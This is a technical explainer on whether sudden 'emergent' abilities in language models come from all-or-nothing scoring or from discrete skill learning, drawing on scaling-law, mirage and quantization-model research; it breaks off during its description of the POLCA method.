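# Hard and Soft Losses, and Whether Emergence Depends on the Training Objective

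## Losses, scores and what counts as emergence

In neural network research, emergence is the sudden appearance of an ability as models grow larger or train for longer. For example, models at several successive sizes may fail almost every problem of a certain kind, and then the next size up may solve most of them. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute these jumps to scoring, because many tests mark answers only as right or wrong, while the network learns from a continuous quantity that improves steadily. Others argue that certain jumps also appear in the continuous quantity and therefore reflect a change in what the network has learned. Another claim is that abruptness depends on which quantity training optimises. Much of the confusion comes from the word "loss". A loss is a number that falls as a model's output improves, and researchers use losses both to train models and to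 evaluate finished ones.

### How training uses a loss

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In its explainer on emergence, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) stresses that the weights start out random and that nobody writes facts or rules into them by hand. Programmers specify only the procedure that adjusts them.

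That procedure, gradient descent, repeats one step many times. The training program feeds a passage to the model and looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. It then computes the cross-entropy, −ln p. This is 0 when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is one half, and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Next the program computes the gradient, a list showing how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

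w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained the models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* this way, using Adam, a refinement of gradient descent. Their standard run took 250,000 steps, each on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

The training objective is the quantity whose gradient moves the weights. A score is any number that researchers compute afterwards from the model's output, and it does not affect the weights.

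### Hard, soft and surrogate losses

The correct answer to "What is 556 plus 497?" is 1053; leaving out the carry from the units column gives 1043. Suppose a model divides its probability among 1053, 1043 and one other wrong answer, and training gradually shifts probability towards the correct one. The figures below are invented, and each answer counts as a single unit.

| Probability of 1053 | Probability of 1043 | Probability of the other answer | Hard loss on the top choice | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
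|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.20 | 0.74 |
| 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

A hard loss is an all-or-nothing score. The 0-1 loss in the table is 0 if the model's most probable answer is correct and 1 if it is not, so 1043 scores the same as any other wrong answer. Exact match and accuracy work the same way, except that higher numbers are better. A soft loss changes continuously with the model's probabilities. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are both soft losses. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest.

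Both soft losses improve considerably from the first row to the second, while the hard loss stays at 1. The hard loss then drops to 0 in the third row, even though the soft losses barely change.

A surrogate loss is a soft loss that developers optimise in place of the hard loss they care about. Cross-entropy works well as a surrogate because it sets a limit on the hard loss. If the top choice is wrong, the correct answer can hold at most half of the probability, so the cross-entropy must be at least ln 2, or about 0.69. A cross-entropy below 0.69 on a problem therefore guarantees a correct top choice. The top choice can also be correct at a higher cross-entropy, as in the third row, where the model is already right at 0.89. Because the same hard loss is compatible with a wide range of cross-entropies, the hard loss can stay flat while cross-entropy falls.

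Training uses a surrogate because the gradient of the hard loss is zero almost everywhere. In the first row, suppose a small change to one weight raises the probability of 1053 from 0.300 to 0.301. The answer 1043 still leads, so the hard loss is still 1. Almost any sufficiently small change to any weight has the same result. As a function of the weights, the hard loss on the top choice consists of flat regions, with jumps where two answers tie. Within a flat region the gradient is zero, so the update rule leaves the weights unchanged. At a jump the gradient does not exist. Averaging over thousands of problems produces more and smaller flat regions, but the gradient within each is still zero.

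Cross-entropy does not have this defect. A model computes its probabilities from raw numbers called logits, one for each option, and the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the correct option's logit is p − 1. In the first row this is −0.70, so training strongly pushes the model towards 1053 even though its top choice is still wrong.

A model can still be trained on the hard criterion by sampling its answers. If it draws an answer at random according to its own probabilities, its expected hard loss is 1 − p, where p is now the pass rate, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. This expected loss is 0.70, 0.61 and 0.59 in the three rows, and it varies smoothly with the weights. A training program can estimate its gradient by drawing many answers, and use it to make the correct ones more probable. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward (1 for a correct final answer,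 0 otherwise) works this way, which is why it is part of the claim that abruptness depends on what training optimises.

### Smooth overall loss and abrupt abilities

On broad collections of text, cross-entropy falls with remarkable regularity. Kaplan and colleagues found that, when data are plentiful, the loss of a model with N parameters follows a power law:

L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and on how the text is split into tokens. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The loss followed similar laws for data and computation, and after an initial stretch it also fell predictably over the steps of a single training run. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, extended the trend in computation by two more orders of magnitude with only slight deviations. The power law is an empirical finding,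 and according to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why cross-entropy follows it.

Performance on individual tasks can look quite different. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They added that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the ability, and that on a graph, performance stays near random up to some threshold of scale and then rises well above random. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), describes this as the definition academic papers use most.

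The short form of the definition is too loose. CSET points out that it leaves out suddenness, although Wei and colleagues plainly did not mean to include abilities that improve gradually with scale. A usable definition must say that the ability is near chance in smaller or less trained models, then rises sharply, and that this rise was not predicted by extrapolation. The sharp rise is better called a jump, whatever its cause, because calling it emergence implies a particular view of the cause.

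Berti and colleagues favour a stricter test, proposed by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, that requires evidence of a compact internal mechanism explaining the ability, not just a steep benchmark curve. This standard is closer to how physicists and biologists use the word "emergence". It also leaves most reported cases undecided, because few researchers have looked for such a mechanism.

The most familiar case is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family, eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The developers wrote 2,000 problems using random numbers from 0 to 999, gave each model some solved examples in its prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct. The six smallest models, with up to 6.7 billion parameters, each scored below 1%. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model scored 80%. Memorisation does not explain the result, because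 a search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 problems. Wrong answers often came from a missed carry, so some answers that scored zero were nearly right.

Over the same range the overall loss should have fallen only modestly. Using the exponent from Kaplan and colleagues, going from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters lowers it by about 5%, and going on to 175 billion lowers it by a further 18%. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) likened the contrast to that between weather and climate. A single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average, and a single task is a tiny part of everything a language model predicts. Addition problems make up so little of the training text that accuracy on them can jump without visibly changing the overall loss. This explains how smooth and abrupt curves can coexist, but not why accuracy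 on addition changed so quickly, and Ganguli and colleagues conceded that it was not clear when or why such changes happen.

Apart from the question of losses, the addition curve also has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so nobody knows what shape the rise takes across that thirteenfold gap. The curve looks like a "hockey stick" partly because researchers usually plot size on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rose by about 1.2 percentage points per additional billion parameters between 6.7 and 13 billion, but by only about 0.4 points between 13 and 175 billion.

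*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on simple addition for LLaMA 3 with 8 billion parameters and 99% for OLMo 2 with 7 billion, both without any fine-tuning for arithmetic. In 2020, models of roughly this size scored 1%. Wei and colleagues had expected such thresholds to move, because better data and training methods can bring an ability to smaller models. They cited 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. So the 13 billion parameters at which addition "emerged" was specific to one family of models and the way OpenAI trained it.

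### The three axes of a jump

The addition figures plot accuracy against model size, so each point is a separate network. Many other graphs use training computation instead of size. For GPT-3 the curve has much the same shape either way, because all eight models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so computation grew roughly in proportion to parameters.

A second kind of graph shows one network over the course of its training. Ganguli and colleagues note that jumps also occur here, in small networks that learn algorithmic tasks, and that researchers call this grokking. These graphs avoid the gaps between model sizes because a researcher can save and test the same network as often as needed.

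The third axis is the training loss, or a close proxy for it. Wei and colleagues plotted accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, against perplexity (the exponential of cross-entropy) on a general text corpus. For Gopher and Chinchilla, the two model families they examined, the curves resembled those plotted against computation, because perplexity and computation moved together. They warned that this need not hold for other kinds of model. The choice of axis also affects how steep a rise looks. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, halving the loss takes roughly nine thousand times as many parameters, so a rise that spans a wide range of model sizes covers only a narrow range of loss.

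### Rescoring a model and retraining one

Two questions about a jump in scores need different experiments. The first is whether the jump disappears when researchers rescore the same model. Rescoring doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers compute a soft loss instead of a hard one from the probabilities or answers the model already produces. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many jumps disappear with rescoring.

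*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) offers an early example of such a comparison. It examined arithmetic in models of increasing size by measuring the loss on the correct answer, and found smooth improvement. The same appendix also describes "phases of learning". The smallest models put no significant probability on the correct names when asked for the first and second presidents of the United States. Larger ones put most of their weight on George Washington for both questions, and only the largest distinguished between the two. A smooth loss curve can evidently coexist with stages that an observer would call different in kind, so a rescoring that produces a smooth curve does not by itself settle what happened inside the network.

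The other question is whether the jump changes when a model trains on a different objective. A different loss produces different gradients and therefore different weights, so it can alter what the network learns and when. Rescoring GPT-3's answers cannot settle this, because the models that showed the jump in addition were trained on next-token cross-entropy, a soft loss. Their developers applied the hard, all-or-nothing loss only when marking the sums. To find out whether training on a hard loss would have made the rise sharper or gentler, a researcher would have to train at least two networks with the same architecture, data and starting weights but different objectives, and then grade both with the same score.

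## The view that all-or-nothing scoring creates the jump

All-or-nothing scoring may have produced GPT-3's jump on addition problems. The researchers who built BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models, raised this possibility in 2022. Berti and colleagues report that the BIG-bench team saw some abrupt leaps, for example in detecting figures of speech, disappear once the score gave partial credit. Wei and colleagues then measured cross-entropy on six BIG-bench tasks with reported jumps, and found it already improving in small models whose accuracy was still near chance.

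Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the observation into a mathematical model and tested its predictions. Their claim is about changing how a model's outputs are scored, not about retraining the model.

### From a smooth loss to a sharp score

The model starts from the assumption that, within one family of models, the cross-entropy per token on a task falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

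loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative. Schaeffer and colleagues chose the power law for illustration, and any smooth decline would do. Since cross-entropy is −ln p, the probability of producing one correct token is p = exp(−loss). Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long (L is a length here, not a loss) and that the test demands every one of them. If success on each token is independent of success on the others, the probabilities multiply:

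exact match ≈ p^L = exp(−L × loss)

For an answer of ten tokens, the formula gives these values:

| Loss per token | Chance that one token is correct | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first row and the third, success on single tokens rises by little more than half, while exact match rises ninetyfold. This happens because the slope of p^L is L × p^(L−1), which increases with p. An extra percentage point of token success adds only about 0.1 points to exact match at 61%, but more than six at 95%. The third column, L(1 − p), is linear in p, so it shows steady progress throughout.

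The formula can reproduce GPT-3's results on three-digit addition if measured accuracy stands for the probability of a fully correct answer. A score of 8% at 13 billion parameters implies that L × loss was 2.53, and 80% at 175 billion implies 0.22. A power law through those two points has an exponent of about −0.93 and gives a score of 0.9% at 6.7 billion parameters. The developers measured just below 1% at that size, so one smooth curve fits all three results.

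That exponent is also about twelve times as large as the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for text in general. At the general rate, going from 8% to 80% would take roughly 70 trillion times as many parameters, whereas GPT-3 needed about 13 times as many. Hard scoring can turn a steady improvement on addition into a jump, but overall loss improves too slowly to produce one. The loss on addition must have fallen much faster than the loss on ordinary text, and the scoring argument doesn't explain why.

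### Whether tokens succeed independently

Tokens in an answer are not independent. For example, a model that mishandles a carry is likely to get more than one digit wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues concede this in a footnote, but defend assuming independence by arguing that the resulting curves look like the published ones.

Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, offer a better defence by defining q as the chance of success at a step when all earlier steps have succeeded. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of completing a task of r steps is then q^r, even if the steps are not independent. Cross-entropy on a written answer already has this conditional form, because the program scores each token given the correct earlier tokens. The losses over the answer add up to exactly −ln of the probability that the model samples the whole answer. This holds even if the tokens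 depend on one another and some are much harder than others.

The approximation becomes inaccurate when researchers average the loss over problems. Suppose a model has zero loss on half of its ten-token problems and a loss of 1.0 per token on the other half. Its mean loss is 0.5, so the formula gives an exact match of 0.7%, but the model gets half of the problems right. In general, applying the formula to a mean loss gives a lower bound on exact match, and two models with the same mean loss can have very different scores. Schaeffer and colleagues make this substitution in their appendix, where they call it "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry".

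The formula also applies when a model samples answers from its own probabilities. Many evaluations instead take the most probable token every time. A token is then right only if the correct option is the most probable one, so there is a hard threshold within the answer as well. Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 both ways.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" first tested OpenAI's four public GPT-3 models, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. Each model saw two solved examples and then had to multiply two two-digit numbers or add two four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump as the models got larger.

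The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the correct one. For an answer of the right length, the expected distance is L(1 − p), as in the table above. By this measure, the models improved steadily with size, and the number of errors grew in proportion to answer length.

Next they kept exact match and enlarged the test. On a test of n problems, the lowest score above zero is 1/n, and a model that is right once in 10,000 attempts has an 82% chance of scoring zero on 2,000 problems. With more problems, all four models scored above chance on both tasks, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L predicts. This result is stronger evidence than the switch to edit distance because the scoring was still all-or-nothing. It shows that the smaller models had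 a slight ability that an ordinary test would score as zero.

Berti and colleagues doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 is off by 7,000, but its answer needs only one edit if each digit is a token. Conversely, 4999 is only one less than 5000 but differs from it in all four digits. A model could lower its edit distance by learning that such answers have four digits, or by guessing the leading digit, without learning to carry.

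This criticism narrows the conclusion but does not overturn it. To argue that the score creates the jump, Schaeffer and colleagues need only show that the outputs were getting closer to the correct strings before exact match rose. Edit distance can show that, though it does not show what happened inside the network.

The small number of models is another weakness. The two largest differ in size by a factor of 26, and a smooth line between them cannot exclude a jump. Berti and colleagues also see irregularities in several of the edit-distance curves and point out that Schaeffer and colleagues claimed a qualitative match with their formula without error bounds or statistical tests.

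Each side has accused the other of using a logarithmic axis to hide the truth. The graph from the enlarged test plots accuracy on a logarithmic vertical axis, where a rise from 10% to 100% takes up the same height as a rise from 0.001% to 0.01%. Berti and colleagues object that accuracy on the longer answers still climbs from below 10% to nearly 100% at the largest size, and that the change of axis makes this look gentle. They are right about the rise, although the small models' above-chance scores count against the claim that those models lacked the ability.

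Some critics instead blame the horizontal axis, arguing that plotting model size logarithmically makes gradual growth look like a spike. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, replotted one of the arithmetic curves on a linear axis in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, and still found a spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He added that a logarithmic axis matches how developers scale models, which is by multiplying their size, as Google did with PaLM at 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

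If token loss follows the same power law at every answer length, a longer answer shifts the curve of exact match against the logarithm of model size to the right without making it steeper. An answer of L tokens needs L^(1/|α|) times as many parameters as a single token to reach the same exact match. With the exponent of 0.93 fitted to GPT-3's addition, a ten-token answer needs about 12 times as many. Long answers look more abrupt because the available models cover both the flat start of the curve and its rise, while for short answers the same models may all be past the flat part. How sharp the jump looks therefore depends partly on which model sizes the developer trained.

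### The survey of BIG-bench

Most other model families with reported jumps were closed to outside researchers, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published results instead. They reasoned that if an ability itself jumps, the jump should appear under any reasonable score, whereas jumps created by scoring should appear mostly under hard scores.

They first used an emergence score from the BIG-bench paper. For a series of models of increasing size, the score is the gap between the best and worst results divided by the typical change from one size to the next (the square root of the median squared change). Of the 39 preferred scoring methods for BIG-bench tasks, at most five showed possible emergence. Since a high emergence score is only suggestive, they also examined a list of cases that Wei had annotated by hand. Those cases involved only four of the 39 methods, and more than 92% of them used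 either exact string match or multiple choice grade, which is the 0-1 loss reversed so that a correct top choice scores 1.

Finally, they looked at tasks where LaMDA, a Google model family, showed jumps in its multiple choice grade. The jumps disappeared when they rescored those tasks with the Brier score.

Berti and colleagues consider the first part of this survey too strict. By their account, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. In an example from Berti and colleagues, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which looks like a clear jump. The changes between them are 5, 10 and 70 points, so dividing the full range of 85 by the median change of 10 gives an emergence score of only 8.5. Berti and colleagues suggest that emergence scores between 20 and 100 might reasonably count as well, though their example would still fall below 20.

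The measure is also biased in the other direction. If several small models all score zero, the typical change is close to zero and the emergence score becomes very large. Hard scores on small tests easily produce these zeros, so the measure tends to pick out hard scores however the models behave.

Wei's hand-annotated list avoids these problems, but the 92% figure is the share of reported cases that used exact match or multiple choice grade, not the rate at which those scores produce jumps. If most BIG-bench tasks used those two scores, they would dominate the list even if jumps were equally common under every score. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that BIG-bench often applies several scores to the same task, and the others rarely show a jump.

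The rescoring of LaMDA is more direct evidence, because it changes the score on a fixed set of outputs. But the evidence is limited, since Berti and colleagues count only three tasks, one of which, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under multiple choice grade. They and Wei also list tasks, such as transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, on which performance jumps even when the score gives partial credit.

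Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that BIG-bench produces so many curves that a few will look abrupt by chance. It has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scores per task and about ten model families, which gives 88,000 combinations, though the paper puts the total at about a million. This supports their doubts about individual cases, particularly where the test was small. It is less persuasive for arithmetic, where jumps appeared in both GPT-3 and LaMDA.

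Multiple-choice tasks need a separate explanation, because the model chooses among a few options instead of producing a long string. Wei and colleagues had already considered compounding errors in 2022 and called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation", since performance on many classification tasks also jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the multiple choice grade metric also has a threshold. On a question with two options, the grade switches from 0 to 1 as the probability of the correct option passes one half.

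All-or-nothing scoring accounts for a step on one question. A benchmark score averages hundreds of questions, and if models began to pass them at widely different sizes, the average would rise gradually. The average jumps only if models begin to pass many questions within a narrow range of sizes. The scoring threshold can magnify a small shift that affects many questions at once, but something about the models or the questions must still make them shift together.

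### Jumps produced on purpose in vision networks

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps by choosing a harsh score. They knew of no reports of abrupt abilities in image models, so they trained some small ones for the test.

One family consisted of autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. As the networks grew, the squared error between the original photographs and their reconstructions fell smoothly. The researchers then scored the networks by the share of test images whose error was below a fixed cut-off. For suitable cut-offs, this score stayed near zero and then rose sharply.

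Another family, convolutional networks trained to read handwritten digits, improved gradually with size when scored on single digits. The new score gave credit only if a network read every digit in a group correctly. With groups of ten, raising single-digit accuracy from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 35% to 90%. A third experiment applied the same rule to transformers, the kind of network behind language models, trained to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets. Both families showed apparent jumps under this rule.

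These experiments show that a hard score is enough to turn smooth progress into a jump. They cannot show that the jumps in language models arose the same way, because the researchers deliberately chose image tasks on which models improve smoothly and then chose scores that would produce a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues toned down their conclusion during 2023. In the May preprint, they wrote that the choice of metric was "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the NeurIPS conference version, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" and allowed that other abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. In both versions, they said their results did not rule out emergence in language models. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested and cites their work as the reason.

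### Errors that compound over long tasks

The same multiplication applies when the units are reasoning steps instead of tokens. Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, wrote questions about Korean holidays, lunar dates and ages that took up to seven steps to solve, and tested 20 language models on them. Models trained with fewer than 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations solved almost none of them, and scores rose sharply above that level.

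GPT-4o compared each wrong response with a worked solution and identified the step where it failed. For each step, Son and colleagues fitted a straight line to the weaker models' results and used it to predict those of the five best models. The predictions were accurate for every step except the last. In one of the two sets of questions, the last step is a simple division, which does not seem like an ability that only large models have, so Son and colleagues suggest that errors had accumulated over the earlier steps.

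Son and colleagues' evidence fits that account only loosely. If errors build up from step to step, the straight-line predictions should worsen gradually rather than fail all at once at the end. Each set also had just 50 questions, so one answer changes the score by two points and very low accuracy looks the same as zero. They present error accumulation as a hypothesis.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked at compounding from the other side and asked how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p and any mistake is fatal, the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s is

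H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 90% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 7 steps. With 99% accuracy the task can be 69 steps long, and with 99.9% it can be 693. The second improvement is less than one percentage point, but it multiplies the length by about ten, as the first does. The loss per step is −ln p, where p is the accuracy per step, so the task length H equals 0.69 divided by that loss, and halving the loss doubles the length.

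The length of task a model can complete therefore grows smoothly as the loss falls, while its success rate on any one long task rises abruptly. On a task of 100 steps, the same three models would succeed 0.003%, 37% and 90% of the time.

To test real models, Sinha and colleagues gave them a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest models, with 4 billion parameters each, were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the total correct for much longer than smaller ones, but by the fifteenth turn even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had made an error in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have reached that point until turn 69.

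Accuracy per step was not constant. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues inserted a chosen proportion of wrong answers into the record of earlier turns. The more errors they inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the record contained no errors. They call the effect self-conditioning, and it makes success on long tasks fall faster than p^L predicts.

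Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show the effect, and their accuracy stayed stable even after a history of only wrong answers. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Among 2025 models, GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If accuracy was constant within a reply, those lengths correspond to per-step accuracies of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%, which would be hard to distinguish in a test of single steps.

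The running total is an artificial task, and the formula for H leaves out self-correction. A model that notices and repairs its mistakes can finish much longer tasks than you would expect from its accuracy per step, so neither p^L nor the formula for H is reliable for tasks that allow such repairs.

### Why a jump in a hard score can still matter

In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, the computer scientist Boaz Barak uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete jumps steadily higher. The chance of clearing the hurdle stays close to zero while the jumps are far too low, then rises quickly as they approach one metre. Height is like a soft score and clearing the hurdle is like a hard one, so the chance of success can rise quickly without any sudden change in the athlete's body.

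Barak nevertheless does not call every emergent ability a mirage. Many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a series of smaller tasks to succeed, and one failure can derail the whole attempt. In such cases the need to get everything right comes from the task, so giving partial credit would not remove it. Researchers also may not know how to break a task into predictable parts before some model has solved it. He argues that even if they could perfectly predict a larger model's loss, they might not know which tasks it will solve that a model trained with a tenth of the computation cannot.

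Wei defends hard scores on similar grounds. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 plus 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but it is no more useful, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. He adds that benchmarks steer research, so they should measure the behaviour people want.

The objection of arbitrariness applies to edit distance but much less to cross-entropy, which gives no credit for the answer 37 because it depends only on the probability of 38. Schaeffer and colleagues can also accept everything Wei says about usefulness, because their argument is about what causes a jump. A score can be exactly what users need and still rise abruptly while the model improves steadily.

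They say the best score may depend on human preferences, but they knew of no study of whether people's judgements of quality have thresholds. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is about what a score shows about mastery of a task, as well as its mathematical form. An all-or-nothing score would suit code, since half-correct code that fails to run may be worthless to a customer. A graded score would suit translation, since a translation with one clumsy word is still useful.

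Wei's remaining objection is that, when he wrote, he had seen no substantial evidence that a smooth score would let researchers predict when exact match will rise. He grants that such a score would be very significant if it did.

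## The view that the jump lies in what the model learns

As GPT-3 models grew, their loss on addition fell much faster than their loss on ordinary text, perhaps because the larger models had learned a skill that the smaller ones lacked. Such a change would barely affect the overall loss. If answers to addition problems made up one token in 100,000, and a model's cross-entropy on those tokens suddenly dropped from 2 to 0, its overall loss would fall by only 0.00002.

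The overall loss can therefore fall smoothly even if the model learns every skill suddenly, as long as it learns them at different times. There must also be many skills, as *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (2025) points out. *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) makes the more general point that step-like curves can add up to any falling curve, including a power law. So a power law in the overall loss is no evidence that the model learns individual skills in steps.

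### Skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a theory of why the overall loss follows a power law. They suppose that predicting text requires a large number of separate skills, such as recalling a fact or carrying out an algorithm. They call these skills quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. A network has either learned a skill or it hasn't, and it learns the most useful skills first. They also assume that the share of predictions that need the k-th most useful skill follows a power law:

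p_k ∝ 1/k^(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant. In the simplest version, each prediction needs just one skill, and lacking it always adds the same amount to the loss. The avoidable loss after n skills is then proportional to the combined frequency of all the skills still missing:

loss left ∝ 1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(α × n^α)

With α = 1, usefulness is proportional to 1/k². The first skill is worth 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9, and all of them together 1.645.

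| Skills learned | Loss left | Share of the starting loss | Share of the remaining loss that the next skill removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.645 | 100% | 61% |
| 10 | 0.095 | 5.8% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.06% | 0.1% |

From 10 skills onwards, each tenfold increase in the number of skills cuts the remaining loss about tenfold. This is a power law, even though the loss falls only in steps. The first few steps would be visible on a graph, but after 100 skills each new one removes 1% or less of the remaining loss. Yet learning the 101st skill removes all the avoidable loss at once on the predictions that need it.

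Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a network ten times as large can hold ten times as many skills. Data must grow faster than model size, because a network needs some minimum number of examples of each skill, including the rare ones. In the table's example, the hundredth skill is useful one-hundredth as often as the tenth, so learning ten times as many skills takes a hundred times as much data.

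The theory also predicts which tasks will show a jump. A task that needs one skill, or several that are close together in the order, should go from failure to success over a narrow range of model sizes. If the skills are spread through the order, performance should improve gradually. This could explain why models begin to pass many questions on a benchmark at similar sizes, since the questions may share a skill. If learning a missing skill causes the jump, the jump should remain when the task is rescored with cross-entropy.

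### Evidence from artificial tasks and language models

Michaud and colleagues checked that the mechanism can work by training small networks on 500 puzzles at once. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether three particular bits in a string of 100 contained an odd or an even number of ones, and extra bits identified the puzzle. The most common puzzle appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth most common. Training minimised cross-entropy, yet the loss on each puzzle stayed on a plateau and then dropped. The drops came at different times, roughly from the most common puzzle to the least common, and the average loss across puzzles fell smoothly as a power law.

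The networks learned many puzzles sooner than the theory predicted, so the loss fell over training steps with an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually underestimates this exponent. Michaud and colleagues also designed the puzzles to fit their assumptions, so the experiment shows that sudden steps in learning can produce a power law, but not that they do so in language.

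*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for treating skills as independent. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat relax that assumption in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). In their version, when a network learns a skill depends on how many examples need it and how hard it is to learn given the skills already in place. When they trained a network on 64 parity tasks, the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the median drop on a single task.

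They also built tasks that combine two skills, where the answer was 0 only if two separate parities were both 1. A network that could compute just one of the parities could determine the answer half the time and would do no better than chance the rest of the time. A 50/50 prediction has a loss of one bit, so the network's average loss should be half a bit. The loss on one such task plateaued near that level, then fell sharply when the network learned the second parity. A task that needs many skills could have so many of these small drops that its loss appears to fall gradually.

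The pattern is less clear in language models. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on about 10 million individual tokens for Pythia, a family of models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The loss dropped at one model size on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes, which they interpret as a sign that those tokens depend on several skills.

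That interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small steps can approximate any gradual curve. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation. They add that even the sharp drops could be noise, since they did not have several runs at each model size.

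They also tried to identify the skills. If two predictions rely on the same part of a network, the gradients of their losses should point in similar directions, so they grouped 10,000 tokens by the similarity of their gradients. One group contained numbers that continued a numerical sequence. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.24. The Pythia loss curve, with a measured α of 0.083, implied an exponent of 1.08. They considered the result encouraging because the difference was within their estimated uncertainty of at least 0.2.

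This support is weak, though. An exponent of 1.24 means α is 0.24, so halving the avoidable loss would take about 18 times as many skills. With an α of 0.083, it would take more than 4,000 times as many. On the parity puzzles, where the true exponent was 1.4, the same method gave about 1.1. Some researchers still use the theory as a working explanation. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), for example, uses it to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation should also scale better.

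### Sudden changes beneath a smooth curve

If most tokens depend on several skills, even the loss on a single token may average over several sudden changes. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA to separate them. Each training step moves the network through weight space, which has one dimension for every weight. The method splits that movement into components along chosen directions, much as one can split a walk north-east into a northward part and an eastward part. For each example x and direction b, it estimates how much of the change in loss came from movement along b:

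change in loss on x due to b ≈ (slope of the loss on x along b) × (distance moved along b)

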